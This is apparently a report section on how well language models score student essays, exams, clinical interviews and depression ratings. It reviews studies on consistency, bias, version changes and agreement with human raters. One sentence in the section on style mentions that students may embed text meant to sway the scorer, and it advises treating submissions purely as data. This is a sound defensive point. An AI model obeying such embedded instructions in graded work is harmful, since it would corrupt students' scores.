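The Berlin group set temperature to zero, and some of the models still varied considerably. This happens because computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total. Commercial services process customers' requests in batches, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the size of a batch can change how the computer carries out the sums. The same prompt may therefore produce slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet hours.

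These differences are tiny, but they can change the score when the model gives a 3 and a 4 almost the same probability. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they mattered most for words with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and that they affected short outputs less than long ones. A model that writes out its reasoning before the score has many more points at which one changed word can lead to a different conclusion.

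*GYROval* (2026) describes an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 texts were identical when the lab used software that kept the grouping of requests from affecting the arithmetic. An institution that runs its own model can use such software, but it makes the model slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%.

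Temperature zero can also hide a model's uncertainty, because the model will return a 3 almost every time even if a 4 was nearly as likely. The setting doesn't make a harsh model fairer either. When Sunkavalli compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 on the Brazilian essays, no model's average score moved by more than 9 points out of 1,000.

Scores may be much less consistent from models that don't accept a low temperature. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) used GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to grade 23 students' programming notebooks five times each. GPT-4.1 gave 15 of the students the same total every time, while GPT-5 did so for only 3, and one student's total varied by 5 points. The study advises against grading with models that don't accept a low temperature unless the builder adds stability checks and human review. Many of the strongest models now have this restriction, though 23 students are too few to show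 how much newer models vary.

The consequences of a changed score depend on where the pass mark lies. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports grading 435 exam scripts four times each. About half the scripts got the same total every time. Only 23 changed between pass and fail, and their average score was 19.9 out of 40, just below the pass mark of 20. A builder could therefore score every script once and rescore only those near the pass mark.

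More definite criteria also make scores more consistent. In *L2-Bench* (2026), models judged each of 76 yes-or-no criteria three times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed none of its verdicts when the prompt included reference material and about 4% when it did not.

### Other responses in the same prompt

Putting many responses in one prompt saves money because the model processes the rubric only once. But the model can then see other students' answers, and the scores it has already given them, when it scores each answer. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) measured the effect on 2,000 short science answers. Five small open-weight models marked each answer correct, partly correct or incorrect, first on its own and then in a random batch of 25.

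In 11% to 22% of cases, moving an answer to a different random batch changed whether the model marked it correct. Rewording the instructions or relabelling the answers changed only 4% to 8% of decisions. One model marked a correct answer about organisms' range of tolerance as correct when it appeared alone and in one batch, but as partly correct in two other batches. Four larger models were more consistent, changing 6% to 15% of their decisions on these answers and on a second task, judging abusive comments.

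An ordinary accuracy check would have missed these score changes. Scoring answers in a batch raised some scores and lowered others, so the models separated good answers from bad about as well as before. Shuffling each batch and taking a majority vote over nine orders left more than half of the changes in place, partly because shuffling doesn't change which answers share the prompt.

Xie and Alanwar recommend scoring ambiguous responses one at a time. Much of the extra cost disappears if the service can store and reuse the shared part of the prompt. The largest model they tested had 32 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models may be less sensitive. Still, the Paris study also put many students' answers in each prompt, and a builder who does the same should run this test first.

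### Prompt wording and personas

Rewording a rubric can change how harsh a model is compared with other models. Sunkavalli reworded each rubric without changing its meaning. The models' order from harshest to most lenient stayed nearly the same in Portuguese (rank correlation 0.89) but changed more in English (0.56). A builder who edits the wording after fitting a severity correction should therefore refit the correction.

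According to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), the order of the criteria in a rubric can also shift the scores when one prompt asks for several. The scores can influence one another too, so that a good overall impression raises them all. Examiners call this a halo effect. Using a separate prompt for each criterion roughly halved the effect in a test on six of Sunkavalli's cheaper models. This matters most for systems that give advice, since their advice depends on identifying which skill is weak.

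Many prompts also begin by telling the model to act as an expert. *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment* (Jung, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on transcripts of 21 German medical students questioning four fictional patients. Two people with medical expertise scored the students' clinical reasoning from 1 to 5 on eight items. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored the same transcripts twice, at a temperature of 0.2 or 0.7 and with or without an expert persona.

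The persona made the scores less like those of real experts. The human average was 3.19. GPT-4o-mini averaged 3.52 at the low temperature without the persona, and adding the persona raised that by 0.27. Raising the temperature instead had a similar effect, and doing both brought the average to almost 3.9. GPT-4o stayed between about 3.3 and 3.4 throughout and came closest to the human average at the low temperature without the persona.

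Most versions gave fairly repeatable scores, with ICCs between 0.76 and 0.87. The four versions of GPT-4o-mini agreed with one another at 0.60 to 0.81, but their agreement with the human raters was below 0.20. GPT-4o's agreement with the human raters was 0.41 to 0.57, compared with 0.45 between the two humans. These figures are imprecise because the study had only 21 students, and both models are old. The study supports the need to test personas more strongly than it supports the claim that they always raise scores.

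### A new model version

A supplier's update can change the model or the software that runs it while the builder's prompt stays the same. Sunkavalli compared five older models with their successors on the Brazilian essays, and every change of version shifted the scores. One of Amazon's models was 125 points more lenient than its predecessor. Scores rose by 45 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, then fell by 133 points from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, the largest shift of all. A builder therefore can't predict the direction of the next shift from the last one, even within a single product line.

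Newer versions may also agree less with experts. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, had seven models score 30 emails by American students of Chinese. GPT-4o reached a QWK of 0.86 with the first human rater, while o1, a later reasoning model from the same company, reached 0.66. Agreement rose for Google's models, from 0.44 for Gemini 1.5 to 0.72 for Gemini 2.0. Thirty emails are too few to rank models reliably, but these results give no reason to accept an upgrade without testing it.

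The test needs few essays because both versions score the same responses, so differences in quality between essays cancel out. In Sunkavalli's data, the gap between two versions' scores varied from essay to essay with a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points. With 20 essays, the average gap is therefore uncertain by about 11 to 23 points. That is enough to detect a shift of 133 points, but detecting the smallest shift in the study, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

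Builders should request a dated version of the model where the supplier offers one. They also need a fixed set of responses with their earlier scores, to reuse for monitoring after launch. If a new version's scores differ, a new severity correction may not be enough, because agreement with the human scores also changed in four of Sunkavalli's five comparisons. Builders can't always keep the old version, as Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 before the study was finished.

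### Length and style

A link between length and score doesn't prove that a model rewards length, since better essays are often longer. A controlled test changes only the length. A student who writes "Mr Miller has acute, substernal chest pain" should get the same score for descriptors after adding "This is a summary of the patient Mr Miller". A Cambridge study also examined surface features, and a study of depression severity examined the length of notes.

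In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) ran a controlled test of whether writing style affects scores. They wrote correct answers to 20 mathematics questions, 20 programming tasks and 20 essay questions. They rewrote each answer in three ways: with grammar errors, in informal language, and with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two open-weight models scored every version from 1 to 10, with instructions to judge only the content and not to penalise style. The table shows how many points the essays lost on average.

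| Rewrite | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In mathematics and programming, the losses were mostly close to zero. The largest was 0.40 points, when Qwen scored mathematics answers with non-native phrasing. This is reassuring for answers with a clear solution, but all the original answers were correct, and the models gave most of the mathematics answers near-perfect scores. Style could matter more when an answer is partly right and the model has to decide how much credit to give.

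The essay result shows that telling the model to ignore style is not enough, but the result may overstate the unfairness. Slang can make an argument less precise, and the study reports no separate human scores for the rewritten essays. If experts would also have taken off half a point, only the rest of the loss is the model's bias. A builder should have an expert score each original and its rewrite without knowing which is which, and drop any pair that the expert scores differently. If the rubric rewards style, the test should cover only the content items.

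Submissions can also contain text meant to influence the scorer, so the system should treat everything a student submits as data to score and never follow instructions in it.

### The writer's language background

Rewritten essays only imitate the way language learners write, so the builder also needs to compare scores for real groups of students. Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, did this with 541 essays by American third and fourth graders. English learners made up 32% of the third graders and 46% of the fourth graders. The study compared three language models with a recent version of Project Essay Grade (PEG), which combines more than 800 text features. The language models received the rubric, a description of the writers' age group and five scored essays. The table gives each scorer's QWK with the human raters.

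| Scorer | Other students | English learners |
|---|---|---|
| PEG | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.63 | 0.54 |

Every scorer agreed less with the human raters on English learners' essays than on other students' essays. PEG had the widest gap, but it was at least as accurate for English learners as any of the language models. Choosing GPT-4o because it had the smallest gap would therefore not have improved agreement for English learners. Part of the gap may reflect a narrower range of scores among English learners, which would lower QWK even if the scoring were no worse.

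Huang and Wilson therefore used three further measures. The first two compared the size of the scoring errors in each group. On total scores, PEG made significantly larger errors for English learners, while the language models did not. The third tested whether a student's group helped predict the gap between machine and human scores after accounting for the human score. It did for the language models, but it explained only about 1% to 1.6% more of the variation, and PEG showed no significant difference. Neither kind of scorer was clearly fairer on these measures.

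For a new system, the comparison at equal expert scores is the most informative because it separates bias in the model from real differences in writing skill. It requires many responses. Suppose the gap between model and expert scores has a standard deviation of one point, and the builder has 50 English learners and 50 other students. The difference between the groups is then uncertain by about 0.4 points either way, so a bias of a quarter of a point could easily go unnoticed. The comparison also assumes that the experts' scores are fair. If the experts mark English learners too harshly, a model that reproduces their scores will pass, so the experts should score without knowing who the writers are.

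## How close models have come to human raters

Published results range from no agreement between models and human raters to closer agreement than two examiners reach with each other, and the choice of model explains only part of the variation. In studies from 2026 that used models of roughly the same age, quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) ranged from 0.33 on university essays to 0.86 on school mathematics. Many other figures come from models that their suppliers have since replaced, so a figure is hard to interpret without the model's name. Even the newest models in the studies below, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, are older than GPT-6.

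### School essays and exam answers

Of the 65 essay-scoring studies that Li and colleagues collected, 32 used GPT-4, 22 used GPT-3.5, five used a Claude model and three used a Gemini model. Most of the QWKs and correlations fell between 0.30 and 0.80, though QWK ranged from −0.10 to 0.97 overall. The researchers did not calculate an average, because some studies reported only their best result and others reported a range or an average. Reporting only the best result probably makes the range look higher than it should. The range also does not show how close the models' agreement with human raters came to the raters' agreement with each other on the same essays.

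Newer models do not always agree with human raters better than older ones do. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini and three generations of Meta's Llama score about 5,300 essays. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). On two sets of essays by students in grades 7 to 10, every model's QWK with human raters stayed below 0.30, while two human raters reached 0.72 with each other. On essays by university students learning English, the best model reached 0.34. Llama 4 agreed with human raters less than earlier Llama models did on the school essays, but more on the university essays.

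These QWKs understate the models' judgement. On one of the school sets, Llama 3's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.57, so it put the essays in a roughly sensible order but used the scale differently from the human raters. Matching the mean and spread of its scores to the human ones would have raised its QWK to about 0.57, still well short of 0.72. The main prompt had no scored examples, and adding two helped only some models on some essays.

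The researchers also read the essays on which the models and human raters differed most. The models gave too much credit to short, thin essays that addressed the question, and took off too much for small language errors in well-developed ones. A grammar checker found at least one error in every essay with the top human score, so the human raters evidently tolerated some errors.

The most favourable results come from a company testing models on its own exams. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) used 32,534 answers to mock GCSEs run by Medly AI, where all three authors work. GCSEs are national exams that students in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. Two qualified examiners had marked every answer independently, and 15% of the answers included handwriting. The prompt contained the question, the mark scheme, the answer and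 a one-line instruction, with no scored examples. The models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting.

| Subject | Best model | QWK, model with an examiner | QWK, examiner with examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Mathematics | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Sciences | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 |

A model can agree with examiners more closely than they agree with each other if it makes fewer mistakes than they do. When two examiners differ, either or both may have made a mistake, so replacing one of them with a more accurate model improves agreement. If QWK behaves like a correlation, even a perfect marker would reach only 0.81 with either English examiner. On this measure, GPT-5.5 therefore did better than a second examiner but worse than a perfect marker would.

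Unlike the Paris study of medical short answers, this one compares the model with each examiner separately, which is fairer. Still, the English result rests on 899 answers to only eight questions, and the 95% interval for the model's advantage runs from 0.04 to 0.14. In mathematics the interval starts at zero, so the model and the examiners may be level. The paper also gives no details of the examiners' training. If they had less than examiners on the real exams, their 0.65 in English would be easy to beat. Most models came close to the best one, and marking 1,000 papers cost from $1 to $120, but the cost had little relation to accuracy. In English the models differed mainly in severity, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 among the harshest.

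Agreement also varies by subject within a single study. Tian and colleagues tested four models from 2025 on 822 responses from the Massachusetts state tests. Each prompt contained the question, the official rubric and sample answers at different score levels. The table shows QWK with the official human scores.

| Model | Mathematics | Science | Reading and analysis | Written expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
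| GPT-5 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.87 | not reported | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

GPT-5 came close to the state's human raters in scoring mathematics, but it was poor at scoring written expression. The mathematics results would therefore have been a poor guide for a school choosing a model to score essays.

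These figures are probably too high. GPT-5 returned usable scores for only 273 of the 332 mathematics responses, 158 of the 262 in science and 128 of the 228 in English. The researchers suspect that models fail more often on long or complicated answers, which would leave the easier ones in the results. The mathematics set also has about five responses per question, mostly scored on a five-point scale, which suggests that many were sample answers chosen to illustrate each score. Such answers are easier to score than ordinary ones, and an even spread of scores raises QWK. The researchers do not report whether any of the sample answers in the prompts were also among the responses they tested.

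### University essays

Corsi and colleagues tested their corrections on 761 psychology essays from OpRaise, a Cambridge-led project. OpRaise's own report, *AI in University Assessment*, breaks the results down by university. The 125 students who volunteered their essays had written them for 87 different assignments, from coursework to supervised exams. For each of three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash), the researchers tried 27 prompts on a fifth of the essays and kept the best prompt. The table compares the models' combined mark with the official one.

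| University | Essays | Same degree band | Average gap in marks | QWK | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The degree bands are first, upper second, lower second, third and fail. Most are ten marks wide, so an error of five marks moves a typical essay into another band about half the time. Agreement of 53% to 63% is therefore roughly what an average gap of 5.2 marks would produce. When the researchers had the models mark 100 essays again over five days, Claude and Gemini gave the same mark at least 98% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 84% of the time.

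All three models compressed their marks, with a spread between 47% and 82% of that of the human marks. On average, the models gave several points less than human markers to an essay the humans marked at 75, and several points more to one they marked at 50. Model and human marks matched on average somewhere between the upper fifties and the low sixties. Compression therefore has the least effect at the boundary between a lower and an upper second, at 60, but it moves many firsts below 70. Some prompts described the usual distribution of marks and told the model to avoid bunching them, but the compression remained even with the best prompts.

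The models also gave higher marks to essays that were longer, used a wider vocabulary, had more complex sentences or used more connecting words. These effects were mostly small, with vocabulary having the largest. Better writing probably does not explain them, because human marks for the same essays were almost unrelated to these features. In Rangel and Davalos's study, by contrast, length alone came close to predicting school raters' scores, and Mathew and colleagues found that models gave short school essays higher marks than people did. Models seem to give length more weight than university markers do and less than school raters do.

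Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) report much weaker results on a smaller sample in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*. The researchers, from Cardiff, Melbourne and Sheffield Hallam, used the ordinary ChatGPT website to have GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria. They compared four set-ups. The first used only the rubric, and in the second the models marked all the essays one after another in the same chat. The third added human marks, and the fourth added human marks and feedback.

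Human raters gave the essays an average mark of 66.1. With the rubric alone, GPT-4o averaged about one mark more and GPT-5.1 nearly four marks less. Marking the essays in one chat raised both models' averages to about 73. The researchers do not know why, and a tutor who pastes in one essay after another would have the same problem. Giving the models human marks and feedback lowered their averages to between two and five marks above the human average.

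These averages hide large errors on individual essays, from 24 marks too low to 21 too high. The researchers estimate that the models' marks rose by only 0.04 for each extra human mark, so an essay with a human mark of 50 would get about 66 from the models, and one with 80 would get about 67.

Errors in the human marks probably explain some of this flatness, since only one person marked each essay, but they cannot explain all of it. Even if two markers' scores correlated at 0.5, a perfect judge's marks would still rise by half a mark for each extra human mark.

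### Why the results conflict

The tasks differ in how much judgement they require. One GCSE question asks for the highest common factor of 84 and 126, and its mark scheme gives one mark for a correct method and one for the answer, 42. University rubrics often separate levels with words such as "good", "excellent" and "outstanding". Kay and colleagues suspect that markers learn what these words mean from experience, while the words give a model little to match against an essay. Yeadon and colleagues found the same divide within physics, where models ranked exam answers and graphs well but not essays. Subject doesn't fully explain the difference, though, because GPT-5.5 did well on the GCSE English questions, which included creative writing worth 40 marks.

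The quality of the human scores varies just as much. The GCSE study had two independent marks for every answer. OpRaise had only one official mark per essay, which the universities had checked in their usual way. OpRaise describes agreement at Cambridge as close to what two human markers would reach, but that benchmark comes from other research. At Manchester Metropolitan, the low QWK of 0.33 could reflect poor scoring by the models, inconsistent human marking across many assignments, or both. Having a second person mark even 100 of the essays without seeing the first mark would help separate these explanations.

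QWK also depends on how much the responses differ in quality. Suppose a model's typical error is 6 marks and its marks have the same standard deviation as the human marks. QWK is about 0.88 if that standard deviation is 12, but 0.50 if it is 6. Fox and colleagues sampled answers from the full range of attainment, while most marks on the bioscience course fall between 52 and 75. A model marking university work can therefore have a much lower QWK than one marking school work without making larger errors.

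The prompt also matters, mostly when it leaves out something important. In one study that Li and colleagues summarise, adding examples of weaker and stronger essays to the prompt raised ChatGPT's QWK from 0.14 to 0.53, and that of Bard, an early Google chatbot, from −0.10 to 0.32. Once a prompt contains a proper rubric, further changes seem to help less. None of OpRaise's 27 prompts removed compression, and a one-line instruction with a good mark scheme was enough for the GCSE answers.

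### Clinical interviews in training

In a common type of practical exam, a medical student interviews an actor who plays a patient. *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews* (Geathers, Hicke and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of ten such interviews. Experts had scored them from 1 to 5 on the 28 items of the Master Interview Rating Scale, such as avoiding jargon. Not every item applied to every interview, which left 174 expert scores. Four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro) scored the transcripts.

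Depending on the model and prompt, scores matched the human raters' exactly 27% to 44% of the time on average, and 67% to 87% were within one point. Random scoring on a five-point scale would be within one point 52% of the time. The models did better at separating scores of 1 or 2 from higher ones, with 75% to 88% correct. But the paper does not report how many students scored below 3, and a rater who passed everyone might have done nearly as well.

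Examples did not improve the scores overall, and they made Gemini's worse. The researchers think the models looked for the examples' wording instead of judging the whole conversation. Choosing the best prompt for each item raised the rate of exact matches to as much as 52%, but the researchers chose those prompts using the same ten interviews that produced this figure. Gemini scored the two items about pacing and non-verbal behaviour from the videos, and its scores matched the experts' less well than chance. That result covers at most 20 scores, and the camera often showed only one of the two speakers.

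Models have done much better on questions with definite answers. Geathers and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 used transcripts of 2,027 recorded exams to judge whether students had summarised the patient's history. Its agreement with human graders reached a kappa of 0.88.

*The Validity of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Medical Students* (Yokose, Hirosawa and colleagues, 2025), a Japanese study, found far lower agreement. Eleven students interviewed a simulated patient with abdominal pain and then wrote a patient note. Physicians watched the videos and read the notes, while ChatGPT (GPT-4, January 2024) received only transcripts and notes. Both scored six skills from 1 to 6. The highest intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.36, for history-taking, and the ICC for the total score was 0.00. ChatGPT's median total was 30 out of 36, compared with 24 for the physicians.

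The missing video is an obvious explanation for the poor agreement on physical examination, because a transcript captures little of the examination. It does not explain the disagreement on the patient notes, which both the model and the physicians read. The model's median score for the notes was 6, the physicians' was 4, and the ICC was slightly below zero. The researchers suggest that the physicians may have compared the notes with what happened in the interview, but the model may also have been too lenient. The study's estimates of agreement are imprecise because it had only 11 students and the physicians' scores varied little. For history-taking, the 95% interval runs from −0.32 to 0.78.

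A larger study shows how much human raters can contribute to poor agreement. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring in a Voice-Based Virtual Standardized Patient*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 92 students at Peking Union Medical College Hospital. Each student spoke for up to 15 minutes with a patient played by a language model. DeepSeek-V3 then scored each interview out of 100, with half the points for gathering information and half for communication. One of ten faculty members also scored each interview, without seeing the model's score.

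The ICC was 0.51 for the total score, 0.54 for information and 0.29 for communication. The faculty had received a short briefing but had not practiced scoring together, and some scored more severely than others. One rater's students had a median of 87 and another's had 95, while the model's medians for the same two groups were 91 and 93. After the researchers accounted for the model's score and the patient case, differences between raters explained 37% of the remaining variation in faculty totals and 52% in communication scores. A student's score therefore depended partly on which rater scored it, which a model could not have predicted from the conversation.

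The students were also too similar for a good test, with half of the faculty totals between 91 and 95. The researchers estimate that the ICC would be about 0.72 in a group with a more normal spread. However, the model's average error was 3.1 points, no better than the roughly 2.7 points from giving every student the faculty average. The rank correlation of 0.50 is better evidence that the model could distinguish stronger interviews from weaker ones. The model's totals ran from 77 to 100 and the faculty's from 84 to 99, so the model did not show the usual compression of scores. These ranges suggest that it was relatively harsh on weaker students, although the researchers describe it as relatively generous to them.

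Agreement has been better on written clinical work with definite items, such as the student records in the Madrid study and the patient summaries in the Berlin study. The selection-interview study and the Japanese study both compared scores from transcripts with scores from video, and agreement was limited in both. Having experts score some interviews from both the transcript and the video would show how much information the transcript loses.

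### Depression ratings

Psychiatrists often describe a patient's depression in their notes without recording a severity score. A Johns Hopkins study, *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes* (2026), tested whether GPT-4o could infer a score from these notes. The scale runs from 1 (not ill) to 7 (among the most extremely ill patients). Three psychiatrists independently scored 77 notes, and agreement between pairs of them, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.77 to 0.78.

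GPT-4o's agreement with the psychiatrists' average score reached a kappa of 0.85, while Llama 4 Maverick's reached only 0.70. As in the Paris study, comparison with an average favours the model, and the researchers acknowledge this. GPT-4o's kappas with individual psychiatrists ranged from about 0.70 to 0.83, close to human level.

Giving GPT-4o six scored notes as examples, one for each score from 1 to 6, did not improve its agreement with the average rating; kappa with the examples was 0.84. The prompt already contained a detailed rubric for depression, and agreement was high without examples, so there may have been little room for improvement. All three psychiatrists had also agreed on the scores of the example notes, so the notes would teach the model little about borderline patients.

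The length of the note mattered more. Kappa was 0.92 for notes at or above the median length of 1,007 words and 0.72 for shorter ones. Short notes probably gave the model too little information. When the model scored too low, the note typically recorded a normal mental state examination and mentioned symptoms only in passing. When it scored too high, it had often given too much weight to one or two findings, and these notes commonly mentioned anxiety or a hospital stay. A system could send short notes to a clinician without scoring them.

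The psychiatrists also worked only from the notes, so the study does not show how well GPT-4o's scores would match those of a doctor who had met the patient. In half of the notes, at least 81% of the text was copied from earlier notes. The researchers had told the model to focus on the patient's current state, and agreement was not significantly worse on notes with more copied text.

Interviews give more information than notes. *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on the 21-item Hamilton Depression Rating Scale in November 2024, using ten simulated interviews in Chinese. Three senior psychiatric nurses wrote the patients' scripts, each with a known score, and took turns playing the patient and rating the interview. The model scored a transcript of each interview three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.

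The intraclass correlation (ICC) with the scripts' total scores was 0.974 for the model and 0.992 for the nurses. The nurses had an advantage because they belonged to the small group that wrote the scripts, although they did not see the scores while rating. The gap was wider on individual items, where the nurses matched the scripts perfectly on 11 of the 21 and the model on two. The model gave every patient a 0 for weight loss, including those whose scripts called for a higher score.

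The model also made mistakes that ordinary software would prevent. In 10 of the 30 scorings it added the item scores incorrectly, and five times it gave a 3 on an item with a maximum of 2. A builder should have the program do the addition and reject scores that are not on the scale.

### Errors at a treatment cut-off

A clinician may start or change treatment when a patient's score crosses a cut-off. Average agreement is a poor measure of errors near the cut-off, because most patients in a varied sample score so far above or below it that an error of two or three points would not affect that decision.

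The Hamilton study classed patients with scores of 18 or more as severe. Its ICC and the spread of the scripted scores imply a typical error of about 2.1 points for the model and 1.2 for the nurses. If the errors follow a bell curve and average zero, the model would put a patient whose true score is 18 below the cut-off 41% of the time, a patient at 20 12% of the time, and a patient at 26 almost never. The nurses would misplace the patient at 18 about 34% of the time and the one at 20 only 2% of the time. No rater can reliably place a patient who is exactly at the cut-off, but the model would misplace patients a few points above it more often than the nurses would. The model's largest error was 6 points, compared with 2 for the nurses.

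The high ICC also depends on the wide range of the patients' scripted scores, from 2 to 27. With the same errors, the ICC would be about 0.75 in a clinic where most patients score between 14 and 26. These figures are imprecise because there were only ten scripts, but they show why an ICC of 0.97 alone cannot justify using a model to decide who gets treatment.

Errors in one direction may also matter more than errors in the other, and a kappa of 0.85 does not show which direction was more common. GPT-4o's score differed from the psychiatrists' rounded average on 31 of the 77 notes, nearly always by one point. It was too high on 22 and too low on 9. If a clinic used such scores to decide who needs more intensive treatment, it could expect more unnecessary referrals than missed patients.

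A total score can also be correct when the item scores are wrong, because the errors can cancel out. In the Hamilton study, the model tended to overrate insomnia and missed weight loss. These errors can mislead the clinician about the patient's symptoms and affect the choice of treatment.

A builder should fix the cut-off before the test and report sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of patients above the cut-off, by the experts' scores, whom the model also places above it. Specificity is the corresponding share for patients below it. Many clear cases in the sample inflate both figures, so the builder should include plenty of patients within a few points of the cut-off and report their results separately.

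### Agreement by task

The table includes some results from earlier sections. The studies used different statistics, so each result is best compared with the human figure in the same row. About half of the tasks have no reported figure for agreement between two people.

| Task | Model | Agreement with human scores | Agreement between humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays, grades 7 to 10 | GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 mini, Llama 2 to 4 | QWK below 0.30 | QWK 0.72 |
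| GCSE English | GPT-5.5 | QWK 0.75 | QWK 0.65 |
| GCSE mathematics | Gemini 3.5 Flash | QWK 0.86 | QWK 0.84 |
| GCSE sciences | Gemini 3.1 Pro | QWK 0.74 | QWK 0.69 |
| Massachusetts mathematics | GPT-5 | QWK 0.95 | Correlation 0.95–0.97 |
| Massachusetts written expression | GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 | QWK 0.39–0.78 | Not reported |
| University psychology essays | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash combined | QWK 0.33–0.61 | Not measured |
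| University bioscience essays | GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 Instant | Up to 24 marks apart | Not measured |
| University physics essays | Five models combined, including GPT-5.2 | Rank correlation 0.03 | Rank correlation 0.05 |
| Medical short answers, Paris | Claude Sonnet 4 | QWK 0.88–0.90 with majority vote | QWK 0.90–0.92 |
| Patient summaries, Berlin | Mistral Large | 77% exact match | Not reported |
| Student medical records, Madrid | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85% exact match | Not measured |
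| Practical exams, 28-item scale | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27%–44% exact match | Not reported |
| Practical exam, Japan | GPT-4 | ICC 0.00 for the total | Not reported |
| Interviews with a voice-based patient | DeepSeek-V3 | ICC 0.51 | Not measured |
| Depression severity from notes | GPT-4o | Weighted kappa 0.85 with average score | Weighted kappa 0.77–0.78 |
| Hamilton ratings from simulated interviews | GPT-4o | ICC 0.974 with script | ICC 0.992 with script |

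## How a detected error becomes advice, and how the advice goes wrong

A score can be slightly off and still be useful. Corrective advice has less room for error because it concerns a specific thing a person did, and it depends on more steps. A camera, microphone or scanner makes a recording, and the recogniser turns it into a list of what the person did. The system compares that list with the correct procedure or answer and picks out suspected performance errors. A language model then explains each error and suggests a change.

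Each link can fail in its own way. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Competency Assessment from Egocentric Video in Simulation-Based Nursing Education*, filmed nursing students treating a mannequin representing a feverish toddler. The students had to calculate a dose of fever medicine from the child's weight, 9.6 kg, and the paper's supplement gives the correct dose as 4.5 mL. Suppose a student uses the weight in pounds by mistake and draws up 9.9 mL. The table gives an invented example of a fault at each link.

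| Link | Possible fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The camera or microphone misses something | Her shoulder hides the patient's wristband while she checks it |
| Recogniser | It misreads or misses a step | It labels her hand-washing as idle time, so the step looks skipped |
| List of suspected errors | A harmless difference counts as an error | She works out the dose on her phone, and the system expected a calculator |
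| Explanation | The cause is wrong | The system blames the 9.9 mL on a misread label |
| Advice | The remedy is wrong or unsafe | It tells her to halve her result, so the next child gets half a dose if she does the sum correctly |

The phone example is realistic. Of the five students pictured in the paper, three used phones for the calculation and two used handheld calculators.

Small faults add up along the chain. If each of the four links after the recording were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, only about two-thirds of the advice would be right at every link (0.9⁴ = 0.66). The recording itself can also lack information the advice needs. Instructors in the simulation rated 23 behaviours, but only 11 of them can be seen on silent video. A system using such video has no basis for advice on how the student spoke to the child's mother.

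### The airway-suctioning study

Phan and colleagues built most of this chain for airway suctioning, which clears mucus from the windpipe of a patient on a ventilator. They had 44 videos of ten experienced nurses and twelve students. They used 32 to train the older pose-tracking method for comparison, and the other 12, from three nurses and three students, to test both methods.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy of 78.7% is the share of the running time it labelled correctly, so long steps dominate the figure. Its macro F1 was only 62.9%. F1 combines precision and recall for each step. For suctioning, precision is the share of the time labelled "suctioning" that really was suctioning, and recall is the share of the suctioning time that the model found. F1 equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. For example, a precision of 90% and a recall of 50% give an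 F1 of 64%.

Macro F1 is a plain average over all the activities, so in one video, taking off a glove, which lasted three seconds, counts as much as listening to the chest, which lasted 26. The gap between 78.7% and 62.9% therefore suggests that the model did worse on brief activities. Accuracy varied from 62% to 90% between videos, and on one student's video the older method did better, at 84% against 72%.

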